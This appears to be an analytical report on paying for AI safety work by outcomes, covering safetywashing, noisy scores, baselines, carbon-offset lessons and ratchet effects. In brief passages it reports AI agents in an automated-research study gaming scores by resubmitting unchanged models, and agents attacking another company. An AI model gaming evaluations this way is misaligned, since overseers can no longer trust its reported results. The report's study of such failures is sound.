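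We can picture f and g as arrows with an angle θ between them. When they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the measure has no distortion. When they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the payer should set b to zero. If noise costs nothing, the best contract captures a share cos² θ of the gain that a perfect measure would allow.

Let f be (1, 3) and g be (3, 1), in units of $100,000, so repairing the cause helps most but training for the test raises the score most. Cos θ and the best rate are both 0.6. The contractor does 1.8 units of training for the test and 0.6 units of real repair. The payer gets $360,000 of value for work that cost $180,000, a net gain of $180,000. With a perfect measure, the net gain would be $500,000.

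In Baker's model, a measure's value depends on whether the contractor's effort moves the score and the payer's aim in the same direction. A measure that tracked safety well before the contract may therefore be useless once money depends on it. For example, models that do well on a public list of failures may also be safer in general, because careful developers do well on everything. That correlation can be strong and still disappear when a contractor starts training on the list.

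### Safety scores that follow capability

One common way to raise a safety score is to build a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores correlate with general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This component explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

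Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by their scores on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable of any two models always had the better safety score, and −100% means it always had the worse. For scale, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

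| Safety benchmark | What a high score shows | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
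| GCG attacks | Resisting machine-written text that provokes harmful answers | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with models' general ability. The results were similar for the amount of computing power used in training, which had a correlation of 83.1% with TruthfulQA scores. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

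Small differences in the scoring rule could greatly change what a contract rewards. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, a common measure, because that score also improves when a model gets more answers right. The correlation was 20.1% when calibration was measured by the root mean squared calibration error. A contract that pays for "better calibration" without naming a measure could reward improvement on either one.

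A contract that pays for higher TruthfulQA scores rewards scaling. The developer trains its next model with more data and computing power, as it had already planned to, and is paid when the score rises. Most of that payment is for improvement that would have happened without the contract. If the contract has any effect, it makes scaling more profitable, and the WMDP results suggest that the larger model will also know more about weapons.

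Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, come close to this problem in a proposal for EU milestone payments. The first developer whose model reached a stated level of safety would win a reward. Their example of a safety measure is factual correctness when a user asks for it. If that measure behaves like TruthfulQA, the likely winner is whichever company was scaling fastest. They would also require good general performance, since the safest model would generate nothing at all. That requirement excludes useless models but gives large ones another advantage.

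A payer can prevent this by requiring the contractor to improve the score of one particular model, without training a bigger one. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a norm, because researchers have often ignored similar norms in later work, but a payer can enforce it by contract. If the contractor needs to be free to build a new model, the payer can instead adjust the baseline for capability.

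In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) considers the overlap between safety and capability the most serious objection to subsidising safety research. He would address it with attestation and audits, and he thinks companies would have little reason to divert a modest subsidy to capability work, since they already invest so much in it. This is a reasonable defence of a subsidy for research costs, but it doesn't protect a payment for a score, because a company can collect that payment without diverting anything.

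*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) goes further and treats the 80% correlation as the share of safety funding that speeds up capabilities. The study does not support that reading, because the correlation shows only that two rankings of models are similar.

### What later studies found

The models that Ren and colleagues tested, such as Llama-3 70B, are now old, and later benchmarks more often test agents, which act through software tools. More capable models are not reliably safer on these tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that how often a model chose dangerous actions had little relation to its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models compared, was among the most likely to choose such actions, while the similarly strong Claude 4 Sonnet was much less likely to. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks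 for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several groups found more capable models easier to attack or more prone to misbehave, but it did not check those results independently.

Comparisons between older and newer models are just as mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct fell in five cases and rose in four, with Grok's rising by 22.8 percentage points. *DeepSight* (2026) found that scores for resisting manipulation dropped from 30–33% in models from 2024 and early 2025 to mostly 1–5% later in 2025, then partly recovered that December. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the larger of two Gemini models was more sycophantic than the smaller in one generation and slightly less sycophantic in the next. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic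 Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones tended to be safer, although model family seemed to matter more than size.

A payer therefore can't assume that scaling will raise a particular score, or that it won't. The payer has to calculate the correlation using the measure in the contract and enough current models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, at first found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

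The choice of metric also mattered on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 between performance on a standard knowledge test and balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. The correlation was only +0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly identifies as safe.

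They also found that one benchmark could not substitute for another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. A weak model can score well on AgentHarm because it fails at the harmful task, so a payer who used that score alone might reward incompetence.

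### Paying for chance

Even a well-chosen measure is usually estimated from a sample, so the result varies by chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to about 10% of a large pool of prompts. The payer tests 400 random prompts before the work and another 400 afterwards, and pays $100,000 for each percentage point drop in the measured rate of dangerous answers. If the rate rises, no money changes hands.

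A failure rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which here is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or 1.5 points. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.1 points.

Suppose the team changes nothing. The measured rate is about as likely to fall as to rise, and only a fall affects the payment. If the measured change is normally distributed around zero and rises count as zero, the average fall is the standard error divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 standard errors. That is 0.85 points here, so the expected payment is about $85,000.

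A team that really halves the failure rate gains little from this, because its result will almost never fall below zero and its good and bad luck nearly cancel out. The luck payment goes mainly to teams that achieve nothing, which makes the contract attractive to them. If the contract is open to everyone, a hundred such teams would expect to collect $8.5 million in total.

Choosing the best of several attempts makes the problem worse. If a team submits ten changes that have no effect, and the payer tests each on fresh prompts and pays for the best, the apparent improvement averages about 2.3 points, which is worth more than $230,000. Limiting the number of submissions is therefore as important as the size of the test.

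Larger tests reduce the luck payment slowly. Four times as many prompts halve it to about $42,000, and reducing it to $10,000 takes around 29,000 prompts in each test. The payer could also deduct $100,000 for each point by which the rate rises, so that luck averages out to zero. Few research teams could pay these deductions themselves, but the payer can take them out of the fixed sum. Using the same hidden prompts in both tests also reduces the noise, because an unchanged model will mostly repeat its answers. The payer can also guard against luck by requiring a minimum improvement before any payment is due.

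### Why a claim is not enough

Testing costs money, so a payer may be tempted to trust contractors to report their own success. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models personal AI agents that report their own success, and the reasoning applies equally to people who care only about the payment. If nobody checks and there is any positive bonus, the agent's best choice is to claim success whatever happened. Su calls an unverified bonus "a transfer": the agent gets it whether or not it does the work, and so has no reason to do the work.

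Checking only some claims restores part of the incentive. Suppose the payer offers $400,000 per fix, checks a quarter of the claims at random and pays all the others. A false claim earns $300,000 on average and a true one $400,000, so fixing a failure earns only $100,000 more than falsely claiming to have fixed it. An easy fix, which costs $50,000, is still worth doing. An attempt on a hard failure costs $300,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, so it raises the contractor's expected payment by only $30,000, and the contractor does better to claim the fix without trying.

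With these checks, the price would have to be $4.0 million per fix instead of $1.0 million to make a hard attempt worthwhile. A fine of $1.2 million for each false claim exposed by a check would also make lying unprofitable, if the contractor could pay it. With only ten failures on the list, it is simpler to check every claim.

### Tests that contractors cannot prepare for

A hidden test set stops contractors from training on the exact questions. But contractors learn a little about the questions from every score, so the payer has to limit submissions and replace the questions now and then. When *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark with newer ones, the average score across 14 models fell by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 0.20. Developers may have trained on the old prompts, or the new ones may simply be harder. In either case, the old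 scores overstated how well the models would handle new requests.

Hiding the questions does not help if the scoring rule is bad. The headline score on R-Judge is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That score beat five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could at least partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Before signing, a payer should score a few such strategies, including refusing every request, to see how much each would earn.

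The contract must also specify which system the test covers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in AIR-BENCH Live only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A payer who wants a safer product may be happy to pay for the filter, but one who wants to learn how to train safer models would learn nothing from those scores and should test the model without the filter.

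Independent adversarial testers can look for weaknesses that no fixed set of questions covers. Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that one group try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge whether the first succeeded. They expect the combined result to be hard to game because different people attack and judge in different ways. The contractor shouldn't choose or pay the testers, and the testers shouldn't earn more when a fix passes. If they earn a bonus for each failure they find, someone else has to confirm the failures so that the payer isn't again paying for unverified claims.

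Some repairs pass a test but stop working when users find new wordings. The payer can repeat the test after, say, six months and hold back part of the money until then. Suppose a lasting repair to an easy failure costs $50,000, and a patch that will fail the second test costs $20,000. The patch saves the contractor $30,000, so the payer has to hold back more than that. If only half of such patches would fail the second test, the payer has to hold back more than $60,000. This is the condition in Fallah and Jordan's model of skipped safety steps, with the held-back money in place of the contractor's share.

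When payment is held back, honest contractors must wait for their money and may lose it for reasons they don't control. For example, the developer might update the model and cause the failure to return. Testing a stored copy of the repaired model alongside the current version would show whether the contractor or the developer was responsible.

Tests can also fail a fix that works, so a contractor needs some way to appeal. If an appeal is just another test, it favours the contractor, because contractors appeal only when they fail. A useless fix with a 5% chance of passing one test has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two. Combining the results of both tests avoids most of this bias. The person who hears the appeal should work for neither side and see the testers' full records.

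### Rules fixed in advance

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. It kept the correct answers to the test secret. Teams saw their scores on half of the test data, and their hidden scores on the other half decided the winner. In 2009, two teams tied to four decimal places, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won under the rules. Even this good measure had limits, because Netflix never used the complete winning system. It judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

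The XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion went much worse. The XPRIZE Foundation launched the $15 million contest for chicken breast and fish fillet substitutes in December 2020, with money from its title sponsor ASPIRE, part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. The three best teams were to share $10 million. During the contest, the organisers gave ASPIRE a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' future investments and licensing deals. Several semi-finalists then left because they could not raise venture capital on those terms, FoodNavigator-USA reported in *Multiple semi-finalists regretfully withdraw from XPRIZE competition following mid-contest rule change* (2023).

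Six teams reached the final in July 2024, and none won. XPRIZE's statement, *UPDATE ON FTNB*, confirms this and adds that the foundation had paid teams $3 million at the semi-final stage. AgFunderNews reported the arguments on both sides in *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*. Four finalists said they had met every pass-or-fail criterion and that, under the rules, the three highest scores should then have won. A judge replied that no team had reached the minimum score, and a contestant answered that the published guidelines didn't include one.

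The foundation also pointed out that its documents gave the judges sole discretion to declare no winner. It may have been within its rights, and the judges may have been right about the food, which had to taste good, be nutritious and affordable, and do little environmental harm. The National (2024) describes panels of chefs, food scientists, environmental scientists and business experts who had to weigh these criteria. But a payer who wants a minimum score can publish it at the start. One contestant told AgFunderNews that all the teams had incurred significant costs beyond what XPRIZE gave them, and many had put resources into products designed for the contest rather than for customers. This contestant and a second one said they would not have taken part if they had known how it would turn out.

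Future contractors will charge more if they think the payer may refuse valid fixes. In the ten-failure example, a contractor breaks even on a hard fix at $1.0 million. If contractors expect the payer to refuse one valid fix in five, they need $1.25 million to break even. A payer who keeps some discretion, as panel prizes require, can limit this extra cost by publishing the scoring sheet, any minimum score and the tie-break rule before anyone starts work. The payer can also apply later changes only to contestants who accept them.

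## Estimating what would have happened anyway

A good test measures how often a model fails after the work is done, but the payer also needs to know how often it would have failed without the contract. Nobody ever observes that baseline, so the payer has to estimate it, and different methods lead to very different payments.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 20% of test prompts when a contract begins and to 8% a year later, and the payer owes $100,000 for each percentage point below the baseline. If the baseline is the starting rate of 20%, the payment is $1.2 million. But over the same year, a comparable model that no contractor worked on went from 20% to 14%, perhaps because every developer had started using better training data. If the baseline is 14%, the payment is $600,000. If 14% is the right baseline, half of the $1.2 million would pay for improvement that would have happened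 without the contract.

The table applies six kinds of baseline to this contract, with invented figures.

| Baseline | Data it needs | Typical error | Expected failure rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last period's level | One earlier measurement | Credits the contractor with every outside improvement | 20% | $1.2M |
| Projected trend | Several earlier measurements on the same test | Assumes the old pace continues | 17% | $0.9M |
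| Comparison group | Similar untreated models | The models differ in ways that matter | 14% | $0.6M |
| Random assignment | Many failures or models to divide by lot | Chance differences between small groups | 13% | $0.5M |
| Forecast before signing | Informed forecasters with no stake | Forecasters depend on the contractor's information | 15% | $0.7M |
| Level adjusted for capability | Scores for dozens of models | The general pattern doesn't fit this model | 18% | $1.0M |

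### Last period's level and the trend

The old failure rate is easy to measure, but using it assumes that nothing else would have changed. The measured rate is also often too high, because payers choose failures that looked bad in a test, and some looked bad by chance. Suppose a payer tests 50 kinds of request on 100 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 14% for all of them. The worst result of the 50 will be about 22%. The same kind of request will average 14% on new prompts, so a contractor who did nothing would earn nearly $800,000. The payer can avoid this by testing the chosen failure again before setting the baseline.

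Extending the earlier trend accounts for improvement that was already under way. If the failure rate fell from 23% to 20% in the year before a one-year contract, a straight line gives a prediction of 17% at the end of the contract. The prediction goes wrong when the causes of the trend change.

Forest conservation projects have run into this problem. They sell carbon credits for keeping deforestation below a baseline, which is often a historical average or trend extended into the future. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) describes the Brazilian Amazon, where government policies greatly reduced forest loss between 2004 and 2012. Projects with baselines drawn from the years before 2004 probably earned credits for some of the reduction that government policies caused. Project developers tend to keep a baseline for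 ten years, so an error in it can last that long.

### A comparison group

A comparison group shows the payer what happened in similar cases that the contract did not affect. West and colleagues used this method to check the baselines of 27 forest projects in six countries. They compared each site with a "synthetic control", a mix of areas without projects, weighted so that its deforestation before the project matched the site's. Any later difference in deforestation between the two is the project's estimated effect.

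Six of the 26 sites with good enough matches showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2%.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, replied that many of the matches were poor. One Congolese project protects dense rainforest inside a logging concession, but three of its four comparison areas are mostly savanna and none is in a concession. They applied stricter tests of whether each control had tracked its site before the project began, and 24 of 30 sites failed. Removing one step from the matching procedure reversed the result in seven places. The estimate for one Colombian project changed from 7,000 hectares of avoided deforestation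 to 2,500 hectares of extra deforestation.

Mitchard and colleagues also corrected two apparent calculation errors, which raised the share of credits with real benefits from the published 6.1% to 9.8%. They thought the remaining flaws made the projects look less successful than they were. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-carbon firm, and one advised Verra, the organisation that certifies the credits.

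A later synthesis, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality*, combined six independent evaluations covering 44 projects. Most of the projects had reduced deforestation, so they were more useful than West's first results suggested, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much reduction as the independent estimates justified. Their baselines were far too generous because of a biased choice of comparison areas and the modelling methods used. The choice of forest data did not explain the gap, which weakens one of the critics' main objections. West co-wrote the synthesis, so it is not fully independent of the earlier work, but it draws on evaluations by several research groups.

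A payer can apply the critics' test to AI models by checking, before signing, whether the proposed comparison model would have predicted the treated model's failure rate over the previous year. The closest match may be a copy of the treated model that receives the developer's ordinary updates but not the contractor's repair. Even this copy lacks any repair that the developer cancelled because the contractor was already working on the problem.

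Good safety work can also improve the model it is compared against. If the contractor publishes its method and the other developer adopts it, the difference between the two models shrinks. The payer then pays less for a method that helped two companies than it would have if the method had helped only one.

Mitchard and colleagues show that when a detector is imperfect, the measured difference between two groups equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If a grader catches 70% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a true gain of 6 points appears as 6 × (0.7 − 0.1), or 3.6 points. The contractor loses $240,000 because the grader's errors hide the other 2.4 points.

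A comparison also adds noise, because it takes four measurements instead of two. With 400 prompts in each test, the standard error of the treated model's 12-point fall is about 2.4 points. The difference between the two models' falls has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so an expected payment of $600,000 has a standard error of about $360,000. A payer who switches to a comparison baseline therefore needs larger tests.

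### Random assignment

The payer can make a comparison fair by choosing at random which half of the failures to offer contracts on. The two halves are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the difference between them at the end estimates the effect of the contracts.

Chance still matters a lot in the ten-failure example. Somebody would fix about half of the list without the contract, so the five unpaid failures would average 2.5 fixes, but the actual number would typically be off by about one. With 100 failures, the share fixed in the unpaid half would typically be within about six percentage points of its average.

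Failures in the same model also affect each other. A repair to a paid failure may fix an unpaid one too, which makes the contract look less effective than it was. A developer may also move staff from the unpaid failures to the paid ones, which makes the contract look more effective. The payer could randomise across developers instead, but only a few companies build the most capable models. Leaving half of a list of dangerous failures unfunded is also hard to justify unless the payer couldn't afford to fund them all.

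### A forecast made before signing

A forecast suits a contract for a single fix, where there may be nothing to compare it with. Forecasters estimate the chance that somebody would make the fix by a given date without the contract.

Even an accurate average of the chance that a failure would have been fixed anyway can mislead a payer, because contractors choose which failures to attempt. In the ten-failure example, the chance averages 50% across the list but is 80% for each easy failure, and the contractors choose the easy ones. A payer who applied 50% to every failure would expect three of their six fixes to be additional, when the expected number is 1.2.

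The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN programme that gives carbon credits to projects in developing countries, relied on forecasts of this kind. A renewable energy project qualified if its expected rate of return exceeded a benchmark only with the income from credits. The developer prepared the calculation, and then the national government, an accredited evaluator and the programme's board each reviewed the application.

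Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested how well this worked for wind farms in India. They could not observe which farms investors would have built without credits, so they looked for subsidised farms that were clearly better investments than unsubsidised ones. They called a subsidised farm "blatantly inframarginal" if it was larger, windier and closer to a grid connection than an unsubsidised farm built in the same state and year. If investors built the worse farm without help, they would very likely have built the better one too.

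For example, the programme supported a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat. An unsubsidised 7.5-megawatt wind farm was completed ten miles away in the same year. It was expected to produce about 5% less power per megawatt of capacity and was three miles farther from its grid connection.

The data covered 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. Calel and colleagues found that 257 of the 476 were blatantly inframarginal and accounted for 52% of the approved credits. Even a lottery would have sent fewer credits to such projects. Both figures are minimums for farms that investors would have built anyway, because some of those farms may fail the strict test. The researchers mainly blame the institutions. The Indian authorities favoured large projects in good locations, which suited their development goals, and the UN board had limited power to vet and reject the projects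 governments sent it.

A payer of safety work could run the same check after a few years of contracts. Suppose a developer spends $80,000 of its own money to fix a failure that few customers notice, and in the same year collects a payment for a $50,000 repair that many customers had demanded. It would almost certainly have made the second repair without the payment. Adding up the payments in such cases gives a lower limit on non-additional payment without any forecast.

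### Adjusting for capability

Some safety scores rise when a model becomes more capable, as the last section described. A payer can estimate how failure rates vary with capability across many models and then apply the pattern to the treated model:

**expected failure rate = old rate + b × (new capability − old capability)**

Here b is the change in the failure rate that usually goes with one more point of capability. If b is −0.4 and an ordinary update raises the treated model's capability by 5 points, the expected failure rate falls from 20% to 18%. This applies Ren and colleagues' advice that developers should claim safety progress only when it is "differential". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise suggests that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default.

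The adjustment can reward a contractor for making the model less capable. If a repair lowers capability by 10 points, the formula raises the expected failure rate by 4 points and the contractor earns another $400,000. The payer should therefore measure capability before the contractor's change, and separately limit how much the repair may reduce it.

### What companies would have paid for themselves

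If a funder doesn't pay to fix a safety problem, the company that sells the model is often the most likely to fix it anyway. One argument from 2026 is that outside work on such problems therefore has almost no effect. Companies gain from safety work because it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. They spend on it until another dollar would earn more in capabilities. If outsiders do some of this work, companies do less of it and can spend the savings on building more capable models.

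Suppose a company gains $500,000 from its first fix, $450,000 from its second, and $50,000 less from each fix after that. Each fix costs $300,000, including the profit the company could have made by spending the money elsewhere. The company stops after five. If a charity gives it two finished fixes, the company makes only three of its own, and the total is still five.

The argument's proponent accepts several exceptions. People who care about extreme risks may do the work better than whoever the company would otherwise have hired, and may stop the company from merely hiding problems. Some companies may also spend more on safety than their commercial interests require. The argument applies much less to work that guards against catastrophe but does little for sales, such as ambitious approaches to alignment, ways of verifying international treaties and political advocacy, so these are better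 uses of outside money.

The argument also holds that visible failures alarm the public and lead companies and governments to do more about safety. Such failures then become less common, and interest fades. Work that prevents minor incidents may therefore displace the effort those incidents would have prompted. The proponent admits that this adjustment is slow and uneven. It would also stop working once AI systems could take over, since there would be no later chance to respond.

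The first part depends on companies spending exactly up to the commercial margin. One reason to doubt that they do is that they don't know where the margin is. Their incentives to invest in safety rose after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If OpenAI had already understood its risks, it would have learned much less from the attack. Outside work on those risks before July could have been commercially useful and still additional.

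A company may also want to spend more but lack the staff. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits progress in alignment, and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In that case, a finished fix from outside doesn't have to displace work the company would have done itself.

Competition and harm to outsiders affect where the commercial margin lies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' reasons to prevent them. Companies that spend heavily on reducing risk may also lose ground to faster rivals. Companies may still spend up to the commercial margin, but these pressures leave much valuable work beyond it.

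The argument is also stronger against giving away finished work than against paying for extra work. If a payer offers the company in the example $100,000 for every fix beyond the fifth, the company makes seven, because with the payment the sixth is worth $350,000 and the seventh $300,000. The payer gets two additional fixes for $200,000. With a baseline of zero, the payer would pay for all seven fixes and spend $700,000 to get the same two additional ones.

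The payer still has to estimate how far the company would have gone without the contract. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) shows one way to start, by reviewing what companies publish and what they have incentives to study. The payer should also ask when the company would have acted. If it would have made the same repair six months later, the contract has bought six months of protection, which may be worth a lot for a model already in wide use and very little for one about to be replaced.

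### Developers who respond by taking more risk

A contract can reduce a model's failure rate without reducing harm. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks a month and 2% of them go wrong. A repair halves the rate to 1%, so the developer feels safe enough to let the agent perform 3,000 tasks a month. Failures rise from 20 a month to 30, but the contractor's score is twice as good because it is based on the failure rate.

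Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related response in a model of a race between developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety, S, and performance, R. Better performance raises its chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe:

**performance = B × R^β**

**odds against disaster = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ**

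A and B are constants, α and β measure how quickly computing power improves safety and performance respectively, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling both S and R multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, those odds fall by 16% when θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. A small subsidy to one developer can also reduce safety, since it may intensify the race. A very large subsidy improves safety, because the subsidized developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

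These results concern cheaper computing power that developers can use for anything, so they don't show that cheaper safety research backfires. A follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, finds that subsidies restricted to safety research promote safety better than general subsidies for computing power. Subsidies that depend on reaching a certified level of safety, or penalties for missing it, can do much better still. The certified level has to be the one the developer will reach after receiving the money, so that the developer can't qualify and then take more risk.

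Outcome payments have an advantage here because they already depend on a result, but the payer has to choose a result that reflects the developer's response. The payer could count harmful incidents as well as the failure rate, or test the system with the permissions and tools that customers give it.

### Automated research during the contract

A baseline that is accurate when the contract is signed can be wrong a few months later. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Its later version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

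Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, they took an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results.

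The researchers took several precautions against false success. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate AI system read the code before each run. The researchers also kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents and used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents' success measure was the share of the gap between the original and perfect scores that a method closed. According to Anthropic, where part of the team worked, this share ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the Petri audits.

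For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

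The cost matters as much as the scores. Each agent used about $4 of inference compute per hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The team also released its code, so a developer that had no plans to fix a failure in January could cheaply attempt a fix in September.

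Suppose a payer promises $1.0 million for each of the four hard failures in the ten-failure example. At signing, it expects contractors to attempt all four and fix 1.2 on average, for $1.2 million. There is a 5% chance that somebody would fix each one anyway, so each additional fix would cost about $1.05 million. A public tool then makes all four easy and raises that chance to 50%. The contractors fix all four and collect $4.0 million, but on average only two of the fixes are additional, at $2.0 million each. Nearly all of the money is also rent, because the work now costs very little.

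The payer can deal with this by running the public tool when the contract ends. If the tool reduces the failure rate from 20% to 11% and the contractor reached 8%, the payer pays for 3 percentage points. This may understate what the contractor added, since nobody might have used the tool otherwise. But the payer could have bought the first 9 points for a few thousand dollars and has little reason to pay $900,000 for them. The contract should state this rule from the start, because a contractor who invested before the tool existed would otherwise bear a loss it could not foresee.

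The tool's result needs checking as carefully as a contractor's. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. The repaired models also followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's capability check passed the models despite these drops because its samples were too small to rule out chance.

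Automated research moves some baselines much more than others. Chen and colleagues needed several good benchmarks for each failure, and results from training against only one did not generalise. Agents have no score to improve when nobody has learned to measure a failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research where mistakes are hard to spot, automated work may look convincing and still contain critical errors. A payer who trusted such work would set the expected failure rate too low and refuse to fund work on an unsolved problem.

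Developers can use the same methods on their own products. In an early experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap on Petri audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result covers only those ten failures, but a company would want to fix failures like these before a sale.

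### Baselines that contractors can move

Contractors gain from a baseline that predicts worse outcomes without them. West told the magazine Eos that forest projects can claim more credits when they predict worse deforestation, which gives their developers a reason to exaggerate. West and colleagues also mention honest mistakes as a possible cause of the inflated baselines, and their data can't show whether mistakes or exaggeration inflated them.

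Calel and colleagues recount how Chinese and Russian refrigerant factories in the Clean Development Mechanism ran overtime to produce HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth much more than the refrigerant. An AI developer could similarly delay a repair until after the baseline test. To prevent this, the payer can test a version of the model that the developer released before anyone knew about the contract.

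Comparison groups can also be manipulated. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately degrade the comparison areas to make a project look better. They suggest that government agencies set baselines for whole regions, so that projects no longer set the baselines they profit from. For AI, an independent body could publish expected failure rates for each type of model, and all payers could use them.

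When contracts repeat, a contractor may want to hide how much it can do, because good results today raise tomorrow's baseline. This is called the ratchet effect. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces the idea to studies of Soviet planning, where a factory that met its target got a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the resulting tradeoff between a larger reward now and a harder target later.

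Suppose a payer offers $50,000 for each fix above a baseline, which starts at four and is reset each year to the previous year's result. A team that makes eight fixes in both years earns $200,000 in the first and nothing in the second. A team that makes four in the first year and eight in the second also earns $200,000, with four fewer fixes. The total depends only on the final year's result, so extra fixes in earlier years don't increase it.

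The early US research tax credit had a milder form of this problem. From 1981, a company could claim 25% of the amount by which its research spending exceeded its average over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned 25 cents immediately, but it also raised the average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. If the company's spending stayed above the average, this reduced its credit by 8.3 cents a year, so it eventually lost the whole 25 cents and gained only from the delay. At 10% interest, the later losses had a present value of 20.7 cents, so the real incentive was about 4 cents per dollar. In 1989, Congress replaced the moving average with a base that a company could not raise by doing more research.

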